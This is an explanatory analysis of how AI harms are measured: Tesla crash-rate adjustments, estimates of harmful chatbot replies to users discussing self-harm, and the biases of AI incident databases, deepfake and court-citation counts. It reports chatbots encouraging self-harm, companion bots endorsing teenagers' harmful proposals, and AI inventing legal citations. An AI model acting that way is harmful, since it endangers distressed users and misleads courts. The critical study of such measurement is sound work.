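Direct standardization would need Tesla's own crash rates on each type of road, with and without Autopilot. An outsider who lacks those rates has to use indirect standardization, estimating from other drivers' data how dangerous freeways are relative to streets and assuming that the same ratio holds for Teslas.

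Goodall also found that adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11 percent, which implies that its drivers tend to be of safer ages than the public. This adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with everyone else. If the same people drive with and without Autopilot, the age factor applies to both rates and cancels out, so multiplying the two results (0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1) does not show that Autopilot has no benefit.

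The remaining 10 percent could be a real benefit or further confounding. Drivers can switch Autopilot off when the weather turns bad or the traffic gets complicated, so the hardest miles on any road may count as miles without it. The 10 percent figure also doesn't measure what the software can do by itself, because drivers prevent some of its crashes, depending on how attentive they are.

Tesla's use of miles per crash also makes its comparison look more favourable, because a 43 percent lower crash rate becomes 75 percent more miles per crash. The *RAVE checklist* recommends crashes per mile for this reason. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while the same gain from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

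Tesla later revised its published crash rates, and Goodall examined the changes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Researchers have little data to check Tesla's rates against. Police records don't show whether driver assistance was on at the time of a crash, and NHTSA's crash data don't include miles driven. National crash rates are a poor substitute because they cover different roads, older cars and other definitions of a crash. If Tesla published its crashes and miles by type of road, with one fixed definition of a crash, anyone could redo Goodall's adjustment using Tesla's own rates.

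## Chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Chatbot companies publish no equivalent of Waymo's mileage, so outsiders have to estimate both how many conversations chatbots have with people in distress and how many of them go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues attempt this for US conversations about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, counting a conversation as harmful if the chatbot responded badly. They estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its 2024 level. The figures do not count injuries or deaths.

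### The question, the evidence and the four trajectories

The framework begins with a "monitoring question" that specifies a subject, an opportunity, a risk event and a timeframe. Here the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots of every kind, including companion apps and voice assistants. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who made teenagers the subject instead of conversations would get a different number from the same events.

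The analyst next estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial or indirect sources, known as proxies.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

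The conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. The directions of the two trends then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

An escalating harm calls for an urgent response, while a concentrating harm calls for measures aimed at the smaller group still exposed. If the evidence cannot establish both directions, the question is unclassifiable, which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a useful finding in itself.

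### Exposure from proxies

No company reports how many Americans discuss suicide with a chatbot, so the exposure estimate belongs to the second tier. It is the number of weekly US chatbot users multiplied by the share who show signs of suicidal planning. The number of weekly users grew from about 34 million to 243 million over the two years.

That share comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The totals are consistent with counting one conversation per affected user per week:

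2024: 51 million average weekly users × 0.15% × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

2025: 154 million average weekly users × 0.15% × 52 weeks ≈ 12 million conversations

The averages here are calculated from the totals. They are consistent with steady growth of about 9 percent a month from 34 million to 243 million, which would give 4.4 million and 12.4 million conversations.

Each input is uncertain. The 0.15 percent figure describes ChatGPT users worldwide in late 2025, but the estimate applies it to Americans, to other companies' chatbots and to all of 2024. The figure is also hard to measure. If 0.10 percent of users showed real signs of planning and OpenAI's system wrongly flagged another 0.05 percent, the recorded share would be 0.15 percent and the exposure estimate would be 50 percent too high. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch most real cases, and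 that its estimates may change materially.

The figure of 243 million weekly chatbot users looks too high. Elsewhere in their paper, Mengesha and colleagues say that only about 249 million American adults use the internet at all. They also cite a 2025 survey in which only 34 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that the total counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. The threefold growth in exposure would still be right if this inflated both years' totals by the same proportion, but growth was slower if using several chatbots became more common.

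### Where the fall in harm per conversation comes from

To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied each month's conversations by an assumed share of bad replies. They set the share at 60 percent from January 2024 to July 2025, 20 percent in August and September 2025, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and 8 percent from October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5. With nₘ for the conversations in month m and bₘ for the share with bad replies:

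harm / exposure = Σ nₘbₘ / Σ nₘ

2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 60%

2025: 4 million / 12 million ≈ 33%

Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives an average of the assumed shares, and exposure affects that average only through how much weight each month gets. If errors in the number of users or the 0.15 percent made exposure ten times too high, harm would also be ten times too high, and harm per conversation would still fall from 60 to 33 percent. That fall follows from the assumption that replies improved, so it is not separate evidence that they did.

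The framework's self-driving example avoids this weakness because its incident counts and mileage come from separate sources. US regulators recorded 537 incidents involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues estimated mileage at about 57 million and 187 million miles. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, or to 0.58 of its 2024 level. That is almost the same proportional fall as for self-harm, but this result could have been different because the incident counts were not calculated from the mileage.

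There are only poor sources of separate counts for self-harm. Incident databases give only a lower bound, far below the millions in the estimate. One version of the analysis used those databases for harm and two surveys for exposure, and its result for the same question was "escalating".

### How much the replies improved

The assumed shares closely resemble results on difficult test conversations. In more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grader marked 23 percent of replies from the August version of GPT-5 as inadequate, compared with 9 percent from the October version. As with OpenAI's other difficult tests, these error rates don't represent average traffic.

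If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often with every model, there would have been about 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The totals would be very different, but harm per conversation would still have fallen to 0.55 of its former level. That figure is wrong only if the models improved by different proportions on hard and ordinary conversations.

OpenAI has published several other measures of the improvement. The reductions in the next table are either OpenAI's own figures or calculated from its scores.

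| Change of model | Evidence | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to August GPT-5 | Assumed in the estimate | 67% |
| | OpenAI, mental health emergencies | more than 25% |
| August to October GPT-5 | Assumed in the estimate | 60% |
| | Live use | 65% |
| | Automated test, over 1,000 difficult conversations | 61% |
| | Production Benchmark on self-harm intent, October | 47% |
| | The same benchmark, run again in November | 0% |
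| GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Assumed in the estimate | 87% |
| | Clinicians judging 630 replies in difficult conversations | 52% |

The assumption about the October update has fairly good support. The 65 percent fall comes from real conversations, though OpenAI was introducing other safeguards at the same time, so the new model may not account for all of it. The benchmark results are less consistent. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on the intent benchmark rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent. When OpenAI ran both versions again for the GPT-5.1 release, each scored 89.3 percent. On a related benchmark about requests for instructions, the second run showed a larger improvement than the first.

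The assumed drop from 60 to 20 percent in August has much less support. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. The assumed drop is a 67 percent reduction, which is consistent with that statement, but OpenAI would probably have reported a reduction that large. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also doesn't mention self-harm among the significant improvements on its difficult benchmarks.

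These results cannot be combined into one series. If the October model gave 52 percent fewer bad replies than GPT-4o and 65 percent fewer than August's GPT-5, then August's GPT-5 would have given 37 percent more than GPT-4o (0.48 / 0.35 ≈ 1.37), but OpenAI reported an improvement. The measures used different conversations and judges, and even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

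The next table shows how the choice of evidence changes the estimate, assuming the steady growth in users described above. The last two rows keep the starting share of 60 percent.

| Evidence for the improvement | August–September | October–December | Harm per conversation, 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares assumed in the estimate | 20% | 8% | 0.57 |
| OpenAI's 25% fall, then its 65% fall | 45% | 16% | 0.69 |
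| OpenAI's 25% fall, then the clinicians' 52% fall from GPT-4o | 45% | 29% | 0.77 |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the decrease is more certain than its size. With exposure tripling, total harm would have at least doubled in the last two rows, instead of rising by two-thirds.

### Replies, conversations and other companies

The monitoring question is about conversations, while OpenAI's measures of live use are based on replies. A conversation with many replies has more chances to include a bad one. If every conversation had 10 replies and each went wrong independently, almost every conversation would contain a bad reply at a rate of 60 percent per reply, and 57 percent would at a rate of 8 percent. The improvement per conversation would then be far smaller than the assumed fall from 60 to 8 percent per reply. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would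 make the difference less extreme.

The error rate per reply may also change with conversation length. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. In October it reported over 95 percent reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, but such a test cannot measure how often long conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

OpenAI's definition of a bad reply is also broader than the one in the monitoring question. Its figures cover replies that do not fully meet its standards, and some of those could still discourage self-harm.

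Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September OpenAI was also starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models instead of the default model. In OpenAI's November benchmark results, GPT-5's reasoning model gave an unacceptable reply in 4.1 percent of the conversations about self-harm intent, compared with 10.7 percent for the default model. The assumed 20 percent may therefore have been too high for conversations sent to a reasoning model.

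The largest extension is from ChatGPT to everyone else's chatbots. Suppose ChatGPT handled 60 percent of the conversations in both years and improved as assumed, while the other chatbots stayed at 60 percent bad replies:

0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60% ≈ 44%

Harm per conversation would then have fallen to 0.73 of its former level. A company's own replies can't reveal whether its competitors improved too.

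### Growth late in the year

Even with the assumed shares, the 33 percent average for 2025 depends on when people used the chatbots. Usage grew throughout the year, so the months with the newest model had more conversations. The table is again based on an assumption of steady monthly growth.

| 2025 | Assumed bad replies | Weight with equal months | Weight by conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 60% | 58% | 46% |
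| August–September | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| October–December | 8% | 25% | 35% |

equal months: (7 × 60% + 2 × 20% + 3 × 8%) / 12 = 484% / 12 ≈ 40%

weighted by conversations: 0.46 × 60% + 0.19 × 20% + 0.35 × 8% ≈ 34%

The published totals give 33 percent. If every month counted equally, harm per conversation would have fallen to 0.67 of its 2024 level instead of 0.55. Both averages use the same assumptions about the models. The 0.55 figure is right for the typical conversation in 2025, and the 0.67 figure is right for a person who used a chatbot equally often all year. The gap comes from the timing of growth, and would not exist if the number of users had been constant.

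A yearly average also doesn't show how abruptly the assumed shares change. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 620,000 in July 2025, then dropped to about 220,000 in August. By December they were back to about 130,000, although there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which cannot detect a rise and reversal within one period. Comparing quarters would show the reversal, if the data were good enough.

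### The simulated weights

Mengesha and colleagues simulate the uncertainty in their estimates rather than rely on a single classification. They report a weight of 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

The simulation uses four quantities, harm and exposure in each of the two years. Each has a central estimate X and an uncertainty factor u, with a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between X / u and X × u. The simulation draws all four values at random many times and classifies each draw. A trend of less than about 5 percent in either direction counts as flat, which makes the draw unclassifiable.

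The simulation also reduces the weight of the four trajectories when the draws disagree about direction. For each of the two trends, it subtracts the smaller of the rising and falling shares from the larger, then multiplies the two differences to get the trajectories' combined weight. Exposure tripled, so it almost certainly rose. The published weights then imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82 percent of draws, rose in 14 percent and was flat in 4 percent. The difference between 82 and 14 is 68 percent, which leaves 32 percent for unclassifiable. Most of that 32 percent comes from disagreement between draws, and very little from flat trends.

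The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although harm was calculated from exposure. Any error in exposure should affect both and cancel out of the ratio, but drawing them independently adds it as extra uncertainty. Uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure would reproduce the published weights to within a percentage point. With those factors, letting the exposure error cancel would raise the weight for mitigating to about 80 percent and lower the other two to about 15 and 5 percent.

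That correction would not make the conclusion much more trustworthy, because the main doubts are whether results from difficult conversations apply to ordinary ones and whether other companies improved as OpenAI did. Mengesha and colleagues provide no formal way to turn such doubts into an uncertainty factor, so the analyst has to choose the factor. The weights describe how far the chosen uncertainty could change the answer, and 58.6 percent is not the measured probability that chatbots became safer.

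### Teenagers and companion apps

An average across all chatbots can fall while some users face growing danger. Suppose companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, account for 5 percent of the conversations in both years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants, bad replies | 60% | 30% |
| Companion apps, bad replies | 60% | 80% |
| All conversations, bad replies | 60% | 32.5% |
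| Companion apps, harmful conversations | 120,000 | 480,000 |

The overall figure is close to the published 33 percent and the overall trend is improving, but the trend is worsening on companion apps, where harmful conversations quadruple.

The rates in this example are invented, but there is evidence that companion apps have weaker safeguards. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 25 chatbots and found that only 7 of 15 companion apps had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 general assistants. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and proposed harmful actions. Companion bots endorsed 58 percent of the proposals, and therapy bots endorsed 25 percent. The gap is very uncertain because only two of the ten bots were companions. Neither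 study measured a trend.

Teenagers need a separate stratum because both their conversations and the safeguards can differ from adults'. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* finds that newer models respond better when a simulated young user speaks explicitly about suicide, but that serious gaps remain. If teenagers more often hint at their distress, a test made up of explicit statements would overstate the improvement in replies to them.

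Surveys capture harm that company data may miss, but they use a different denominator. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The figure is almost a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but the two measure different things. The survey asked young people about their experiences with any chatbot at any time, while OpenAI counted users of all ages who showed signs of planning in one week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

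ChatGPT's average error rate has become harder to interpret since August 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for users the company judges to be under 18. If teenagers' conversations go wrong more often than adults', moving teenagers to a separate version would lower the main version's error rate even if nobody's conversations improved. A fair comparison would standardize the periods before and after the change to the same mix of ages. That may become possible, since Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI plans to publish separate results for under-18s.

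Early outside assessments of the teenage safeguards were unfavourable. Common Sense Media's tests found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes another report of failures, in the system that is supposed to notify parents. Such tests can show that a safeguard is unreliable, but calculating an error rate for teenagers would also require the number of conversations in which the safeguard was needed.

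### Total harm and harm per conversation

On the published estimates, total harm grew by about two-thirds even as each conversation became safer:

total harm, 2025 relative to 2024 = 3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.7

Because the number of conversations tripled, the share with bad replies would have had to drop from 60 percent to below 20 percent for the total number of bad replies to fall. The assumed average for 2025 was 33 percent, so the total rose. If the October model had handled all 12 million conversations at its assumed rate of 8 percent, about 960,000 would have been harmful, less than half the 2024 total.

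A low percentage can also involve many people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time was 1.2 million people a week. If only 1 percent of them received a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that a mitigating label can accompany growing harm, and that a reassuring label could be used to excuse inaction. They also count every harmful conversation equally, whether the reply encouraged self-harm or only failed to discourage it. If the worst replies had become more common while milder failures declined, the rate could still have fallen.

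The count also leaves out benefits. For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting the crashes that human drivers would have had. The equivalent for chatbots would be to ask what people in distress would have done without one. Some would have spoken to a friend or a crisis line, and others to nobody. Neither the number of conversations nor the share of bad replies measures the size of those groups.

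## Incident databases and what gets reported

The estimate for conversations about self-harm relies on an assumed rate of bad chatbot replies, because no public source counts them. For most other harms from AI, the main running counts come from databases built largely from news stories. These counts depend on how likely an incident is to be reported, which differs between kinds of harm and changes over time.

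### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which cases qualify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Unproven allegations therefore count, as do near misses such as a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone.

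The OECD runs a larger monitor in which software collects news stories in many languages. An AI model labels each event as an incident, or as a hazard if harm could plausibly happen but has not. For example, it labelled a story about the potential use of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives totals from the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest month, and averaged 326 a month over half a year. The AI Incident Database has 362 for the whole of 2025, roughly a tenth of the OECD monitor's monthly rate. Stanford HAI considers the AI Incident Database's human-edited records better, but notes that editors add cases more slowly and that their coverage favours English-language media and high-profile events.

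### What one entry stands for

An entry can cover harm to one person or to thousands. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors had to choose between one entry for the scandal and a separate entry for each family. Chatbots raise the same problem, because even a rare error can affect thousands of people when millions use the same model.

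*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries that editors added from May to July 2026. One entry covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Two others each cover a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Counting entries therefore gives the two crashes twice the weight of all the reported bans combined.

Sorting incidents by severity would help, but people disagree about severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The tracker uses a language model to rate incidents. Several models' ratings matched the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts' ratings had matched each other, though this is a low standard.

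Existing severity labels can also measure something other than how badly people were hurt. Abraham and colleagues tried to weight self-driving incidents by a severity field in the database, and found that neither the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of May 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 had the top rating. The field describes an incident's impact on national security.

### The yearly totals

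| Year | Incidents in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 |
| 2024 | 233, later 265 |
| 2025 | 362 |

The yearly number of reported incidents stayed under 100 until 2022. RockCyber reports that the previous AI Index put the 2024 total 56.4 percent above the 2023 total, and the 2023 figure is calculated from that increase.

The 2024 total has grown because editors keep adding older cases. It had risen from 233 to 265 by July 2025, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). Stanford HAI's comparison of 362 with 233 gives growth of 55 percent. Using 265 would give 37 percent, but it would compare a recent year's first count with an older year's revised count. Comparing two first counts is fairer if editors were about equally far behind both times.

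The 2025 total has been growing too. Atherton's list gives each incident's date and database number. Of the first 122 entries added from May to July 2026, only 41 describe events from those three months, and 37 describe events from 2025.

This makes the pace of new entries a poor guide to current events. Editors added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton's roundup for those months. The numbering implies 109 from February to April, and editors added 148 from May to July. But at least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of AI-generated media around its election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Without those 15, the increase over the previous three months would have been 22 percent instead of 36. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

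### Incidents per user

Use of AI has grown faster than the count. In the self-harm estimate, the average number of weekly US chatbot users tripled from 51 million in 2024 to 154 million in 2025. Dividing the incidents by the users gives

2024: 233 / 51 million ≈ 4.6 incidents per million users

2025: 362 / 154 million ≈ 2.4 incidents per million users

The number of incidents per chatbot user has halved, but this ratio doesn't measure risk, partly because the number of chatbot users is the wrong denominator for most of the incidents. Of the 148 entries from May to July, Atherton puts only 11 in the group for chatbots and personal harm. Another 27 are scams and impersonations, whose victims may never have used AI, and 18 involve cars, robots and other machines.

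Any shortage of editors' time also lowers the quotient. If editors had time for only 360 cases a year, the quotient would fall whenever the number of users rose, however much harm AI was doing. The actual limit is less strict, since the yearly total has kept growing.

Adoption figures can miss growth in how much organizations use AI. ComplexDiscovery, citing the AI Index, reports that 88 percent of organizations use AI and that generative AI has reached 53 percent of the population. These shares cannot exceed 100 percent, so they will barely rise even if each organization does ten times as much with AI.

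A survey doesn't depend on news coverage, because every organization in it answers the same question. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. The remaining group, which must have had more than five or not known, shrank from 28 to 21 percent, so the average number of incidents may not have risen, although Stanford HAI describes the change as an increase. Surveys also miss incidents that organizations didn't notice.

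### Self-driving incidents checked against official records

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how closely a database built from news reports tracks events. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts with California's from January 2019 onwards. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

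The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Moving one series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. (Abraham and colleagues give the length of the comparison as 85 months, but their dates span 74, so the exact figures may need correcting.)

The relationship is weak partly because the monthly counts are small. Over the whole period, the monthly incident count had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Counts of events that occur independently at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, so most of the variation could be chance. Even if the database had been a random sample of the official collisions, the correlation would probably have been only 0.4 to 0.5. The two sources also cover different events, because the database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a driver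 supervising.

Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by the level and recent trend of the counts. They did this separately for each source. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

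This test was somewhat unfair to the database, which had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were assigned a phase that never occurs in the official series, so they could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Agreement is still poor, but the 0.062 figure makes it look slightly worse than it is.

Collision reports and the incident database can show opposite trends. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the incident database, self-driving risk appeared to rise slightly over the next six months because the press covered the story heavily.

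### A fall that the data do not establish

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The database has 39 incidents for that period and the companies drove 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents per month stayed flat, and the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month.

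Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more danger. The evidence is weak. The p-value for the fall is 0.27, so a slope at least this steep would appear in more than a quarter of samples even if the true rate had not changed. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval for the monthly change of about −0.065 to +0.019. Over four years, that is consistent with anything from a fall almost to zero to a rise of about 0.9 per million miles.

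The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone. Growth in other states would add to the incidents counted but not the miles, making the rate look worse than it was. The Waymo crash rates don't have this problem because their crashes and miles come from the same fleet.

Because the automatic method did so badly, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts read the incidents and judge the phase. They tried this on the same data and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The last two roughly mark the start and end of the period of highest risk in the official series. The result is promising, but the people making the judgement already knew the industry's history and had compiled the official series. A stronger test would use experts who had not seen the official data, on a kind of AI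 whose history is less familiar.

### Correcting for delay

Recent months always look too quiet, because some of their incidents have not yet come to light. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which scales up each recent count according to how complete such counts have been in the past:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point

If 4 of last month's incidents have been reported so far, and usually only 20 percent have been reported by this point, the estimated total is 4 / 0.20 = 20. Abraham and colleagues applied this method to 296 deepfake incidents. Of the incidents since 2021, half had reached the news within a day and 97.7 percent within four months, so they adjusted only the last four months and never multiplied a count by more than five.

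The method assumes that delays stay the same. If journalists start reporting deepfakes faster, the estimate for last month will be too high. The correction also covers only the delay between the event and the news report, not the further delay before an editor adds the case. Atherton's list suggests that this second delay is often much longer.

### Correcting for media attention

When a subject is in the news, journalists look for more examples of it. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real growth in deepfake harm with a regression:

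log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

A rise of one standard deviation in worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, is 0.85 to 4.2, so the effect could be very large or absent.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Attention can lead reporters to incidents, but shocking incidents also draw attention, as the fake images of Taylor Swift did in January 2024. When they do, searches are partly a result of the harm, so adjusting for them removes some of the real increase.

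The databases can also influence the news. In early 2026, Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage could prompt more stories, some of which would become new database entries.

Abraham and colleagues measure excess risk as what the regression does not explain. Because the regression includes a curve over time, this measure shows departures from the long-run trend more than the trend itself. They found that excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, although recorded incidents did not surge until 2023.

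They also looked for effects of particular policies by comparing the three months before and after each one. Excess risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002), which they take as evidence that early action by platforms worked. But the database had only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each three-month window would contain less than one incident on average, which is far too few to show that the policy had any effect.

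### GitHub stars as exposure

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars as a substitute. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

Stars are a weak sign of use, because people can star a tool they never run, and heavy users may not star it at all. Star counts also leave out commercial apps and chatbots that make images, which need no programming and probably reach far more people. Suppose stars tripled over some period, recorded incidents rose sixfold and the true number of deepfakes rose tenfold. Recorded incidents per star would double, while recorded incidents per deepfake would fall by 40 percent.

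The meaning of the latest data depends on the choice of denominator. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. After adjustment, the risk was close to its historical average, because the number of stars, which served as the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had just grown faster than incidents. When they changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months, they still found a lasting rise in risk beginning around 2022, but every version used stars, so this doesn't test whether stars were a sensible choice.

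### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who use AI to draft court filings sometimes cite cases that do not exist. At least eight of the entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 concern such errors, including one by the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Six of the eight date from 2025. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a much more specialized database of court decisions that deal with invented material.

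Both sources count only the errors that someone caught, so the usual identity for recorded incidents applies:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with an invented citation × share caught and recorded

Surveys of lawyers can help estimate the first factor, but they count people rather than filings. A lawyer who tried AI once may give the same answer as one who uses it for every brief, and the surveys leave out people who represent themselves. The last factor is even harder to estimate. The next table shows which error rates would be consistent with an invented total of 600 recorded cases in a year.

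| Filings drafted with AI | Share caught and recorded | Implied share with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50% | 0.024% |
| 1.5 million | 10% | 0.4% |
| 500,000 | 1% | 12% |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues allow an estimate only when the range is within a factor of 100, so this range is too wide for one.

The trend is no easier to read, because courts and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Suppose that AI models improve while checking becomes stricter:

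| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.6% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Share caught and recorded | 2% | 5% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 600 |

Recorded cases triple, although the number of faulty filings rises by only a fifth. Dividing by the number of AI-drafted filings doesn't solve the problem, because recorded cases per filing rise by half, from 0.02 to 0.03 percent, while the true error rate falls by 40 percent.

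Invented citations in court filings are easier to check than most AI harms, because anyone with access to legal records can look them up. Researchers could draw a random sample of filings each year and check every citation. If 12 of 2,000 filings contained an invented one, the rate would be 0.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 1.0 percent. The yearly samples would show a trend that did not depend on courts noticing the errors. To attribute the errors to AI, the researchers would also need to know which filings were written with its help.

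### Estimating what goes unreported

Other industries have measured what share of their incidents get reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of these reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Even if the number of incidents stayed the same, better reporting could raise the count by at most a tenth when 91 percent are already reported, but up to twentyfold if only 5 percent were.

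When two lists cover the same kind of harm, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose one list has 300 incidents and another has 200, 40 of which are also on the first. The first list seems to include 40 / 200 = 20 percent of all incidents, which implies a total of 300 / 0.20 = 1,500. Epidemiologists call this capture–recapture. It assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents tend to use the same news stories, so their overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

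### The argument about missing denominators

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field, because without such data nobody can tell which policy a rise in reported harms warrants. Adoption figures aren't enough. An estimated 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies, for example, use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

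Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, so Santoro is too generous in regarding self-driving cars as the one field largely free of the problem.

The hardest choice is in medicine, where Santoro describes three possible denominators. One is every output of an AI system, another is every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation from it, and the broadest is every patient visit in which AI is active. The rates differ greatly. If a hospital had 30 harmful events, 3 million outputs, 100,000 decisions and 20,000 visits, they would be

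per output: 30 / 3 million = 0.001%

per decision: 30 / 100,000 = 0.03%

per visit: 30 / 20,000 = 0.15%

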